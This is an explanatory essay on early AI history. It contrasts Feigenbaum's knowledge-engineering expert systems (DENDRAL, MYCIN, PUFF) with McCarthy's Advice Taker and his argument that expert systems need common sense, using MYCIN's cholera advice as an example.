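# Edward Feigenbaum and John McCarthy on domain knowledge, generality and common sense

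## Two research programs at Stanford, and what their founders said of each other

The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and John McCarthy worked in the same Stanford department from 1965 and led two of the best-known artificial intelligence groups of their time. They disagreed about what a program needs in order to behave intelligently. Feigenbaum thought it needed detailed knowledge of a particular field, while McCarthy thought it needed common sense, written in mathematical logic so that a program could use the same facts for many purposes.

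McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 and a few years later invented LISP, a programming language that AI researchers used for decades. Feigenbaum led the group that built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements, and MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. Both are expert systems, programs meant to embody the knowledge and ability of a human expert in one field. The facts and rules of thumb about that field are the program's domain knowledge, and Feigenbaum called the work of getting them from an expert and encoding them "knowledge engineering". Builders often wrote this knowledge as production rules, each with a pattern and an action that the program carries out when the pattern matches its data. Some of DENDRAL's chemistry fits this form easily. For example, a rule can reject any candidate molecule that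 has two oxygen atoms bonded to each other, because such compounds are unstable.

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and reasoning about actions, time, objects and people that nearly all humans have. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy included the facts that dogs are flexible three-dimensional objects with a characteristic feel and smell, and that other agents have likes, goals and fears. Generality usually means how wide a range of problems a program can handle. McCarthy also used the word to mean how easily someone can extend the program to new problems.

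### The Advice Taker

McCarthy set out his plan in "Programs with Common Sense", a paper he gave in 1958 at a conference at Teddington, near London. He had considered other ideas before, but this was the first he continued to believe in. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he described telling the mathematician John von Neumann about an earlier scheme to represent a brain and its surroundings as finite automata, machines that step between a fixed number of states. Von Neumann urged him to write it up, but McCarthy decided it was a bad idea because he could not represent knowledge in the structure of such a machine.

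"Programs with Common Sense" described a program, the Advice Taker, that did not yet exist. McCarthy started from the difference between programming a computer and instructing a person. A programmer issues orders in sequence and has to understand how a program works inside to change what it does. Someone instructing a person can mostly state facts and rely on the listener to see what follows. McCarthy wanted users to be able to improve a program's behavior in the same way, without knowing more about its internal structure than they need to know about a human's.

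McCarthy's ultimate aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do. He put that off because he thought that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". If it can't represent a fact that a user types in, it can't represent the same fact when it finds it alone. So he defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what it is told.

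In the paper's worked example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program starts with five facts about where things are, each written as a logical sentence. One, `at(I, desk)`, places the man at his desk. The other four put the desk and the car at home, and the home and the airport in the county.

The program also has a rule that `at` is transitive (if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z), and two facts about getting around: one can walk within the home and drive within the county. The goal is itself a sentence, `want(at(I, airport))`. The deduction then runs roughly like this:

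1. The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so the man can walk from the desk to the car.
2. A general premise holds that whoever has gone to a place is at that place. Walking to the car therefore produces `at(I, car)`.
3. Home and the airport are both in the county, the county is drivable, and the car is at home. From the car, then, the man can drive to the airport, which produces `at(I, airport)`.
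4. A chaining rule joins the steps. If one action leads from situation A to situation B, and another leads from B to C, then doing both in order leads from A to C.
5. A final rule turns the plan into behavior: if the present situation is A, and a sequence of actions leads from A to something wanted, do the first action in the sequence.

The conclusion is `do(go(desk, car, walking))`. This is an order, and the program obeys it. Then the cycle begins again from the new situation.

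This example shows, on a very small scale, the generality McCarthy wanted, because very little in it is specific to airports. To send the man to a library in the same county, a user would add one sentence about where the library is and state a new goal. The rules about walking, driving and chaining would stay the same.

The example also drew an objection at the conference from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He pointed out that if `at` means something like "in the immediate neighborhood of", it isn't transitive, since a long enough chain of neighbors would put everything next to everything else. He granted that a machine, like a person, might still reach true conclusions from false premises. This rule is easy to repair, but other everyday relations raise the same problem, because somebody has to state each one in a form that stays true when the program combines it with all the others. Nearly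 fifty years later McCarthy still thought logic was "fundamental", and he told the Computer History Museum that the problem of representing common-sense knowledge, in logic or any other way, was at best partially solved.

### Feigenbaum looks for a sandbox

Feigenbaum came to the subject through psychology. In January 1956, when he was an engineering student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon, who taught in its business school, walked into his class of six and announced that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. It was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. Feigenbaum thought he was there by luck. He told the computer scientist Donald Knuth in the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum 1994 ACM Turing Award Recipient* (2007) that his high-school adviser had never mentioned MIT, and that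 he might have met McCarthy instead if he had gone there.

Simon asked Feigenbaum to explain decades of psychologists' measurements of how people memorize nonsense syllables such as DAX and JIR. EPAM, the computer program he wrote for his doctorate, had to reproduce those results. It grew a tree of tests, adding a branch only when it needed one to tell two syllables apart. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum recalled that he and Simon had behaved so much like psychologists that he never explored the tree itself, which later became an important structure in computer science.

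By the early 1960s, when he was teaching at Berkeley, Feigenbaum had tired of building programs to match human data. He wanted "really smart machines", and he didn't think the puzzles then in fashion would lead to them. He saw induction as the large problem: taking in data, building a model of the world from it, testing the model and revising it. The introduction to *Computers and Thought*, the 1963 collection he edited with Julian Feldman, describes AI as strong on deduction and weak on induction. To work on induction, he needed what Newell and Simon called a "task environment", a domain with real problems and real knowledge in which a researcher can try out ideas. He also called it a sandbox. He considered and rejected several before realizing that the builders of chess programs had gone to chess experts and chess books, and that the experts in induction were scientists.

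DENDRAL began as a collaboration between Feigenbaum's group and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who supplied the science. Lederberg's Stanford laboratory was working on an instrument to look for life on Mars, and it needed a way to work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Lederberg had an algorithm that listed possible structures, and Feigenbaum's group knew how to search a large set of possibilities without examining every one.

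At the outset, neither man was trying to build a narrow program. McCarthy wanted a machine that could eventually learn from experience, and Feigenbaum wanted one that could do what scientists do with evidence. Both found that they would first have to tell the machine a great deal, but Feigenbaum's group did this very differently from McCarthy. The group interviewed chemists, gave the program their knowledge to serve one task, and judged that knowledge by whether the answers improved.

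### One computer, two groups

McCarthy moved from MIT to Stanford in 1962. With money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, he set up the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) to work on computer vision and robotics. He wanted programs that could do more than tell one picture from another, because a robot has to locate an object and describe its shape in order to pick it up.

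Feigenbaum moved from Berkeley to Stanford on January 1, 1965. He told the Computer History Museum that he had let McCarthy know he was looking for a new position, and that McCarthy took the idea to George Forsythe, the head of computer science, with what Feigenbaum thought was a very positive recommendation. Feigenbaum's own effort was small compared with SAIL. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), he said he hadn't worried about finding computer time because McCarthy was getting a PDP-6, a large machine for its day, and DENDRAL could run on it. DENDRAL also ran in LISP, McCarthy's language. McCarthy in turn said he had taken the idea of list processing, on which LISP rests, from Newell and Simon, though he disliked the language they used for it.

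DENDRAL moved from SAIL's computer to an IBM machine on campus, with ARPA paying for the extra computer time. Feigenbaum gave two practical reasons for the move. First, SAIL's time-sharing system, which let many people use the computer at once, was so good that everyone wanted it, and it was badly overloaded. He blamed robot experiments, a programming-language project and above all the composer John Chowning, whose work on synthesizing musical sound used enormous amounts of computing. Second, SAIL was in the hills off campus, so a chemist who came to be interviewed had to drive twenty minutes each way.

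Feigenbaum's account of why he left McCarthy's laboratory is more convincing about the motive than about the date. He connected the move with ARPA officials who served in the 1960s, but the language project he complained of belongs to about 1970. The part about Chowning's music is easy to confirm, since McCarthy independently mentioned letting the musicians use the machine. If a quarrel over doctrine had driven Feigenbaum out, he would probably have felt free to mention it, even though he was talking about a living colleague to Nils Nilsson, a friend of both men. In the same interview he dismissed Marvin Minsky's celebrated idea of frames, a kind of data structure, as a new name for something he had been using since the 1950s. Still, his account is one participant's memory, decades later, and it doesn't rule out that differences in outlook made the move easier.

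DENDRAL grew into the Heuristic Programming Project, which by the mid-1970s had its own large shared computer, similar to McCarthy's and funded by the National Institutes of Health. The two groups remained in one department. Feigenbaum chaired it from 1976 to 1981 and had to find room on the main campus for SAIL, which was moving down from the hills. He spent one quarter in Tokyo and another in Paris, and McCarthy stood in for him as chair during one of them. Around 1979 McCarthy returned to his own work on formalizing common sense, and in 1980 he published circumscription, a method for drawing conclusions from incomplete facts.

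### What each said of the other

In his best-known comparison of the two, from the 2007 oral history, Feigenbaum argued that AI is not much of a theoretical discipline and that ideas have to be shown to work in particular tasks. He called himself a discoverer, someone who learns from experiments he sets up, and called McCarthy "more of an inventor", who "doesn't play around with his ideas a lot in experimental task domains".

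The remark is a fair description of the Advice Taker. McCarthy published the design without a program, and used the airport example to illustrate it rather than test it. But the remark fits his work on common sense much better than the rest of his career. He ran a laboratory full of robots, and he told the Computer History Museum that he had originally wanted time-sharing so that a researcher could sit at a terminal, watch what an intelligent program did and improve it.

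McCarthy wrote about Feigenbaum in a review of *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. The book took its name from a Japanese government project to build computers for "knowledge information processing". Feigenbaum had been lecturing on the subject around the country, and McCorduck listened, asked questions and wrote it up, in what he called the role of a knowledge engineer. He wanted to reach people outside the field, including the legislators and officials who would have to fund research. By his count the book sold about 500,000 copies, including translations. The book is the most public statement of his view of knowledge. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) wrote that its two main points were that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s and that America was in deep trouble unless it organized a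 systematic effort to compete.

McCarthy's review, in the April 1984 issue of the magazine *Reason*, is courteous. He introduced Feigenbaum as the leader of one of the major groups that had pioneered expert systems, and granted that these systems were starting to produce results "that companies will pay money for". He found the authors "properly cautious" about what sort of American project to launch, and agreed that an Apollo-style program would be a mistake. He expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering.

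McCarthy objected to the project's timetable. He argued that some of its goals, including common-sense knowledge and reasoning, required "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the project and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He doubted that the problem suited engineers on three-year loan from computer companies. He also complained that in the United States and Britain the hope of quick applications had "lured too many students away from basic research". That last complaint comes close to criticizing Feigenbaum's own work, though McCarthy did not name him in making it. McCarthy allowed an online discussion group to reprint *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1984), and that text contains the same objections.

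Feigenbaum would have disputed the word "applications", since he told the Computer History Museum that his group had never been an application shop and had stumbled on useful programs while working toward something bigger. Along the way he had given up hope of a general method. In 1963 he had written of "the general pattern recognition problem", but in 2007 he said he no longer believed there was one and didn't put much hope in "general anything in AI".

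The two groups shared a funder, a programming language, a department and for some years a computer, and McCarthy had helped to bring Feigenbaum to Stanford, so "two camps" is too strong if it suggests rivals that kept apart. The intellectual difference was real, but Feigenbaum acknowledged that common sense mattered to one of his own goals. He thought that a machine could get knowledge on a human scale only by reading, as students do, because no team of engineers could enter it all by hand. He distinguished reading scientific texts from reading in general, which he said was a hard problem "because it involves all of common sense knowledge".

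## Experiments behind Feigenbaum's claim that knowledge gives a program its power

Feigenbaum's confidence in specific knowledge came from DENDRAL. His group added chemical knowledge to the program one piece at a time, and after each addition they could count how many wrong molecules it no longer had to consider. He told the Computer History Museum that they were "titrating" knowledge into the program, as a chemist adds a solution drop by drop. *On Generality and Problem Solving*, by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971), was the main summary of the results for computer scientists.

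### How DENDRAL worked

DENDRAL's mass spectra came from an instrument that fires electrons at a sample and sorts the charged fragments by mass. Each spectrum lists the fragments' masses and abundances. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) explained in *DENDRAL*, their retrospective on the project, that this evidence is statistical because the molecules in a sample don't all break in the same places and some fragments break again.

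The hard part of working back from a spectrum to a molecule is the number of candidates. Four carbon atoms and one oxygen, with as many hydrogens as they will hold, fit together in 7 ways. Ten carbons and one oxygen fit together in 989. By 1970 DENDRAL went from the spectrum to an answer in four steps:

1. The planner looks in the spectrum for signs of particular groups of atoms. It passes each group on as a "superatom", which the later stages treat as a single unit, together with the weights of the pieces attached to it.
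2. The structure generator lists every molecule that fits the plan, once each, and leaves out chemically unstable arrangements.
3. The predictor works out what mass spectrum each candidate would produce.
4. The program compares the predictions with the real spectrum, discards candidates that fit badly and prints the others in order of plausibility.

The generator contains no knowledge of mass spectrometry. The predictor contains the general theory of how molecules break, and the planner contains special rules for particular families of compounds.

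The rule for ketones is an example of such knowledge. A ketone has a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen between two carbon chains. This carbon-oxygen group has a mass of 28. The molecule tends to break next to the group, which can stay with either chain. The masses of the two fragments that carry it therefore add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. The planner looks for two peaks that satisfy this sum, and for further peaks 28 mass units below each of them, where the chains have lost the group.

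For 3-octanone, which has a mass of 128, the peaks fall at 57 and 99. Subtracting 28 from each gives 29 and 71, the masses of a two-carbon chain and a five-carbon chain. The formula allows 698 structures, but only eight of them are ketones with chains of those sizes. DENDRAL generated four, so its other rules must have eliminated the other four, and the predictor ranked the correct one first.

### Where the speed came from

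The group had started without these special rules. For amino acids, the generator used a theory of mass spectrometry so crude that they called it "zero-order", and it did fairly well. Threonine has 1,758 possible structures, of which 238 are stable. The program generated two and ranked the right one first. It did less well on leucine, where it generated 288 candidates and the right answer tied for second. With larger molecules, the generator produced too many candidates and the predictor took too long to test them.

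One obvious remedy, calling the predictor with its much better theory every time the generator added a piece to a structure, failed because the predictor was too slow to call so often. The predictor's theory was also strongest on the ends of a molecule, while the generator built each molecule outward from the center. The program already contained the right chemistry, but in a form that gave the generator little help in choosing what to add. If Feigenbaum's view is taken to mean that more knowledge is enough, this result is a problem for it.

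Rewriting the theory as quick tests for one family of compounds at a time worked. For the amines, which contain nitrogen, the planner had a list of 31 possible groups around the nitrogen atom, each with its own conditions that the spectrum had to meet. An average amine problem took about half a second, while the ketones and ethers had taken minutes with the earlier planner. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that these specialized methods could be up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones in the program.

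That figure is an upper estimate, and it mainly reflects a change in the form of the knowledge. The three authors described the change as a move from "first principles" in the predictor to "cookbook recipes" in the planner, so much of the gain came from restating chemistry the program already had.

### Knowledge or data?

The amine results raise another problem because the program also received a second measurement, a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which often shows how many methyl groups a molecule has. A methyl group is a carbon with three hydrogens, and in these compounds every carbon chain ends in one.

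| Compound | Possible structures | Left using the mass spectrum | Left with the methyl count from NMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-n-pentylamine | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| 3,7-dimethyl-1-octanol | 989 | 211 | 41 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl ether | 151,375 | 780 | 21 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

The last compound was the largest amine. The mass spectrum reduced its candidates by a factor of about 11, and the methyl count then reduced them by a factor of more than a million. The mass spectrum had left exactly four times 321,198 candidates, and 321,198 is the number of ways to arrange a saturated branch of 17 carbons. Apparently the planner had narrowed the atoms near the nitrogen to four possibilities and had not narrowed down the rest of the molecule.

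The NMR data determined the rest of the structure. Two of the molecule's three methyl groups are attached to the nitrogen, which leaves one for the end of the long chain. Any branch would add another methyl group, so the chain must be straight. This case is unusually favorable. For a branched molecule such as 3,7-dimethyl-1-octanol, counting methyl groups still leaves dozens of candidates.

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum used a case like this, with more than 1.25 million candidates cut to one, to show how much a program can gain from one more source of knowledge. He called the addition "data and knowledge" and described the knowledge as a simple theory for interpreting the NMR spectrum. No experiment separated the effect of the data from that of the knowledge. But the 1971 paper noted that human experts with only the mass spectrum would be in the same position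 as the program, "or perhaps worse", which suggests that the program lacked a measurement. Most of the gain in the largest case probably came from the data. The 3-octanone result is better evidence for Feigenbaum's claim, because the planner reached four candidates from the mass spectrum alone. Tri-n-pentylamine is also good evidence, because the program had already used the mass spectrum to cut nearly 125,000 candidates to 40.

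All of these compounds belong to a narrow class with no rings and one main chemical group each. The three authors wrote that DENDRAL was an expert on some families even compared with the best human performance, but performed "as a novice, or worse" on "most of chemistry". Later versions handled rings and worked mainly on steroids and related compounds. In 1977 Feigenbaum still claimed expert performance in interpreting instrument data for only a few families.

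DENDRAL's structure generator was always general. A later version, CONGEN, could list the structures of any kind of molecule once a chemist had typed in the constraints, and Feigenbaum said that no human could match it at this. Its advantage came from an algorithm that listed every structure exactly once, so at least some of DENDRAL's power lay outside its specialist knowledge.

### The big switch

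Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg used these results to take a position between two extremes. They put "GPS-like and Advice-Taker-like models" at one extreme. GPS was the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell and Simon, and the Advice Taker was McCarthy's unbuilt design. The three authors saw both as attempts to find universal methods and a universal way to represent problems. They thought such systems had trouble translating particular tasks into the general form, and that their methods became less powerful as they became more general.

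The opposite extreme was the "big switch hypothesis", a name they took from George Ernst and Newell. On this view, a general problem solver is a collection of specialists with a switch that selects the right one. Its supporters pointed to human experts, who are weak outside their own fields. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to also be an expert algebraist.

DENDRAL had such a switch at the front of its planner, with positions for ketones, ethers, amines and so on. But all the specialists described molecules the same way, and they guided the general generator without replacing it. The authors thought the most important position might be the default, which sent a problem to the general methods when no specialist was available.

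They had also written a program, the Planning Rule Generator, that made new specialists. It deduced the planning rules for a family of compounds from part of the general theory of mass spectrometry. It produced rules for alcohols, ethers, amines and two families of sulfur compounds, and DENDRAL then used those rules to solve problems. They thus used one body of theory both to test candidates and to produce specialists. This is closer to McCarthy's hope of using the same facts for many purposes than the paper's remark about the Advice Taker suggests.

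The paper is less persuasive as an argument against the Advice Taker. In its experiments, "general" meant able to handle any ring-free organic molecule, which is a much narrower range than everyday life. The paper also treated GPS and the Advice Taker as the same kind of program. Feigenbaum recalled that GPS kept its knowledge in a small table of perhaps two dozen facts, whereas McCarthy wanted a large stock of common-sense facts. DENDRAL's results are evidence against a general method with little knowledge, but they couldn't test McCarthy's proposal because nobody had built that stock of facts.

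The authors also left open how a program should set the switch. DENDRAL guessed which atom other than carbon and hydrogen the molecule contained, and tried another guess if no specialist's tests succeeded. That works when there are a few families to try, but a program facing any problem would first have to recognize what kind of problem it had. In their retrospective, Lindsay and colleagues conceded that DENDRAL's success "does not, of course, decide the issue" between general and specific approaches, though it did attract attention.

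### Dating the slogan

The phrase most often linked to this work is "in the knowledge lies the power". Feigenbaum said in 2007 that this was the message of a paper he prepared in 1968 for a workshop in Edinburgh run by the computer scientist Donald Michie. Stanford's library catalogue lists the paper as Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971), *On Generality of Problem Solving*. According to a note there with Feigenbaum's initials, he gave the talk in 1968 and first published the generalization in 1971.

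The 1971 paper can't simply be the text of that talk, because it describes the program as of July 1970 and cites work from 1969 and 1970. It does quote a 1968 passage in which Feigenbaum described a "kind of 'law of nature'" by which a problem solver's power falls as its generality rises, and rises with "task-specific information". So he had the idea in 1968 and published detailed evidence for it in 1971. The 1977 essay contains wording close to the slogan, "in the knowledge is the power". Feigenbaum may well have said the phrase much earlier, but he seems to have later confused the talk with the paper.

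His position also hardened. The 1971 paper calls general problem solvers "too weak" to support high-performance systems while describing the big-switch view, which it then modifies. In 1977 Feigenbaum quoted the passage without its opening words, "In this view", and presented it as his group's own position. He now held that a program's power comes primarily from the specialist's knowledge and "only very secondarily" from its method of inference.

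### MYCIN

DENDRAL covered only one science, and Feigenbaum wanted to try the idea elsewhere. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student also studying computer science, developed MYCIN as his doctoral work under Buchanan's close supervision. Stanley Cohen, a professor of pharmacology, and other Stanford physicians supplied the medical knowledge. The program asked a doctor about a patient with a blood infection or meningitis, identified the likely organisms and recommended drugs.

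MYCIN reasoned backward from a possible conclusion, finding the rules that could support it and checking their conditions. If it couldn't establish a condition from what the doctor had typed, it looked for other rules that could. Under Rule 85, for example, if the culture came from the blood, the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and rod-shaped, and the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defenses, then there is suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

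The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which expresses the expert's confidence in the rule and was not calculated from patient records. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), a scheme Feigenbaum called "ad-hoc but simple". If another rule had pointed to *Pseudomonas* with a certainty of 0.4, the total would have been 0.6 + 0.4(1 − 0.6), or 0.76.

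In an early evaluation, experts reviewed MYCIN's decisions, and in 90 percent of the cases a majority judged them the same as their own or as good. The design's weakness was that the judges knew they were assessing a computer. Victor Yu and colleagues published a stricter test in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They collected ten treatment plans for each of ten meningitis cases. One plan was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the plans without knowing who had produced them.

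The raters found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 65 percent of their judgments. The five faculty members scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, and the student scored 30 percent. Eight raters judged ten cases, so MYCIN led the best faculty member by two judgments out of 80, too few to show that it was better. But it clearly performed at the level of specialists on this task. The low scores overall also show how much the specialists disagreed with one another, so a program could hardly have scored close to 100 percent.

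The MYCIN test supports Feigenbaum's claim that a simple method with enough expert knowledge can match experts. It doesn't compare knowledge with inference as sources of power, since nobody ran the program with the same rules and a better method of reasoning. All ten cases also fell within the field the physicians had written the rules for.

### What EMYCIN could reuse

William van Melle, another doctoral student, removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the parts that asked questions, chained rules and combined certainties. The result was EMYCIN, for "Essential" or "Empty" MYCIN. Feigenbaum and his colleague Penny Nii tested it on diagnosing lung disease from breathing measurements. They spent a long afternoon and evening with a lung specialist from San Francisco, then visited him weekly for two or three weeks. Within about a month they had a working program, PUFF.

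PUFF had 55 rules, which the group drew from 100 chosen cases. On 150 other cases, it agreed with the expert's interpretations about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a match had to have the same degree of severity or could be one degree off. This measures PUFF's agreement with an expert, which is slightly different from how often it was right about the patient.

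EMYCIN was general because its method of inference worked in more than one field, but it contained none of MYCIN's knowledge. What the physicians had said about bacteria was no use for PUFF, so Feigenbaum and Nii had to begin again with a new expert. McCarthy wanted facts stated once to remain useful when the task changed, and EMYCIN did nothing toward that. It did show that the knowledge was the part of a new expert system that took the most work, because the rest was already built.

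When the Defense Department asked Feigenbaum's group to identify Soviet submarines from underwater sound, he first tried DENDRAL's method of generating candidates and testing them. It failed because there was no sensible way to list every possible submarine in every possible place. The group then turned to a method from a speech-understanding project at Carnegie Mellon, in which a program builds up partial guesses at several levels, from lines in the sound spectrum to machinery to whole vessels, and uses each level to support the others. This worked better than Feigenbaum expected. The program needed a great deal of knowledge about submarines and the ocean, but it also needed a different way of reasoning from DENDRAL's.

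### The cost of asking experts

The DENDRAL group had to get an expert interested before it could draw on his knowledge. It wanted Carl Djerassi, a Stanford chemist and one of the world's authorities on mass spectrometry. Feigenbaum recalled that they deliberately showed Djerassi poor results. When he said they were stupid, they were ready to ask what he knew about mass spectrometry that they didn't. Djerassi assigned members of his laboratory to help, and one of them, Alan Duffield, worked with Buchanan almost daily.

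PUFF took less than 50 hours of its expert's time, but DENDRAL took years of work on one chemical family after another. The 1971 paper called the process "tedious and expensive", and by 1977 Feigenbaum was calling knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building such programs. A system called TEIRESIAS addressed the problem in MYCIN. When a doctor disagreed with a diagnosis, it led the doctor back through the chain of rules to the one that seemed wrong and helped to correct it.

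Meta-DENDRAL was designed to find rules from data instead of through interviews with chemists. It took the spectra of known molecules and interpreted each peak as the possible result of breaking particular bonds. It then searched for rules, starting with one that covered any break in any molecule and making it more specific as long as the evidence supported it. Finally, it merged redundant rules and revised those that predicted peaks that weren't there. For one family of ringed molecules, which chemists hadn't fully worked out, it found rules that the group published in a chemistry journal. But the researchers had specified what form a rule should take, which they knew from years of interviewing chemists.

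The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. We recognize a face, for example, without being able to say how. If experts have such tacit knowledge, interviews might not capture it at all. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that he didn't believe in tacit knowledge. He thought knowledge stayed tacit only until someone drew it out by interviewing the expert about specific situations.

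In 1977 Feigenbaum had sounded closer to Polanyi. He wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing" and often can't explain his own performance, but that careful analysis of many particular problems could uncover this private knowledge. The two statements therefore agree about what an interviewer can achieve, but differ on whether the interviewer faces any unusual obstacle.

PUFF and MYCIN show that interviews can produce rules good enough to match experts on some tasks, but not that the experts had been using those rules. An expert who explains a judgment may be constructing the reason afterward, and the rule can still work. Both programs also received their evidence in a form that suited rules. A machine measured the patient's breath for PUFF, and a doctor examined the patient and typed in the findings for MYCIN. If some of a physician's skill lies in noticing that a patient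 looks ill, neither program tested Feigenbaum's denial.

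## McCarthy's analysis of MYCIN and his case for common sense in logic

Specialists rated MYCIN's advice on cases from the field its rules covered. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) accepted the good scores and looked at what the program did outside that field. He called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognize their own limitations.

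A program can have the first fault without the second. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease and its bacteria only after Shortliffe's group had finished MYCIN. A user who typed in an organism missing from the program got the reply "unrecognized response", and so at least learned that MYCIN could not help with that disease. The second fault is more dangerous because the program gives an answer and the user may believe it.

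### What MYCIN could not represent

McCarthy began with the program's ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for. MYCIN's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. He added that even patients were "not really part of the ontology", because MYCIN asked many questions about one patient and never compared one patient with another.

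In an earlier draft, *Expert Systems and Common Sense* (1982), McCarthy describes two family members with identical symptoms, one of whom dies after the recommended treatment. Any doctor would consider that death before treating the other, but a user had no way to tell MYCIN about it. McCarthy wrote this from memory and noted that someone should check the details.

Shortliffe's technical description of MYCIN, in *Details of the Consultation System*, supports most of McCarthy's analysis. MYCIN sorted the things it reasoned about into ten types, including cultures, organisms, drugs and the patient. One consultation could involve several cultures or organisms, but only one patient. McCarthy put his point too strongly, since MYCIN did represent the patient, with a name, an age and allergies. He also overstated the absence of illness, since MYCIN recorded diagnoses such as meningitis, though only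 as labels, without representing how an illness developed over time.

In *Common Sense Knowledge*, the middle part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN's rules led from findings to drugs and contained nothing about what the drugs would do. The physicians who supplied the rules had considered the effects, but only their conclusions went into the program. MYCIN therefore couldn't tell a hospital when a patient would be ready to go home, or answer the question "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?"

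For the same reason, MYCIN couldn't plan. McCarthy imagined an antibiotic that works only in patients without a fever. To use it on a patient with a fever, a program would have to find a way to bring the fever down, check that it had gone, and then give the drug. This requires predicting the effects of each step. MYCIN didn't need to plan because its task was narrow. McCarthy admitted that he didn't know enough about bacterial diseases to say whether treating them sometimes requires planning.

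MYCIN's builders largely agreed with McCarthy. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a 1984 book that Buchanan and Shortliffe edited, describes EMYCIN as a tool for analyzing a "snapshot" of data, suited to diagnosis but not to planning.

McCarthy also thought that MYCIN would be difficult to modify to learn from experience because it had no variables for patients. This argument is weaker. MYCIN could store patients' data, although no rule could compare the records. Its builders said that they lacked the resources to try learning from cases, and that when a chain of several rules ends in a bad recommendation, an expert has to work out which rule is at fault. Variables for patients would not have solved the problem of finding the faulty rule.

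### The cholera patient

As an example of a program failing to recognize its limits, McCarthy described a patient with the cholera bacterium in his intestines. Given this organism, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that "most likely the patient will be dead of cholera long before that". Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and MYCIN's advice didn't mention fluids.

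Current guidance supports McCarthy on the treatment but not on his claim that the patient would "most likely" be dead. WHO's fact sheet *Cholera* (2026) states that the disease can kill within hours, and that severely dehydrated patients need intravenous fluids quickly, together with oral rehydration solution and antibiotics. The antibiotic is secondary to the fluids. According to UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, it shortens the diarrhea and reduces the amount of fluid the patient needs. But most people who carry the bacterium have no symptoms, and most of those who fall ill have a mild or moderate case. McCarthy's claim is reasonable only for a patient with severe cholera who gets no fluids.

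Treating cholera also requires the kind of planning McCarthy wondered about. In its *Cholera patient treatment flowchart* (2024), the Global Task Force on Cholera Control tells staff to check for shock and dehydration, give fluids accordingly, and then examine the patient again. They can consider sending the patient home once several conditions are met, including four hours without watery stools. MYCIN assessed a patient at only one point in time, so it could not have managed this even with an added rule about fluids.

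Shortliffe's description suggests how MYCIN arrived at tetracycline. One rule recommends a choice of five drugs on the sole condition that the organism is *Bacteroides*. With rules like this, the name of an organism is enough to produce a prescription. Rules tied only 25 of the 120 organisms on MYCIN's list to evidence, so the program could accept a name without having much knowledge of the disease. By 1978, MYCIN could tell users that it treated infections outside its few specialties as if they were infections of the blood, but only if they asked the right question, such as one about pneumonia.

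MYCIN was meant for blood infections and meningitis, and cholera is an infection of the gut, so the example is evidence only that the program didn't detect when a case was outside its field, not that it performed badly within it. Feigenbaum's method also allows an easy repair, which is to add a rule that makes the program decline intestinal infections. But someone has to foresee the problem to write that rule, so McCarthy's argument depends on there being too many such problems to foresee. One example can't establish that, and MYCIN was never used on the wards, where doctors might have found out how common such problems were.

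McCarthy expected the physician to know that the diarrhea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. In the audience discussion included in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, one questioner argued that at least two of the three actors involved, the program, the physician and the patient, needed common sense for the patient to be safe. By that standard, MYCIN could do without it if both humans had it. McCarthy replied that the physician "is supposed to supply the common sense", and that whether the program needed it too was "not clear in the MYCIN case".

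Nobody used MYCIN routinely. Its builders blamed the cost of computers that could run it, gaps in its medical knowledge, and an interface that required busy doctors to type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Their explanation doesn't settle the matter either.

### Six kinds of everyday knowledge

McCarthy listed six kinds of common-sense knowledge. He thought the most important concerned situations that change as a result of events, especially the program's own actions. The next kind concerned simultaneous events. In the cholera patient, the antibiotic kills bacteria while the damaged intestine loses fluid, and the outcome depends on which process prevails.

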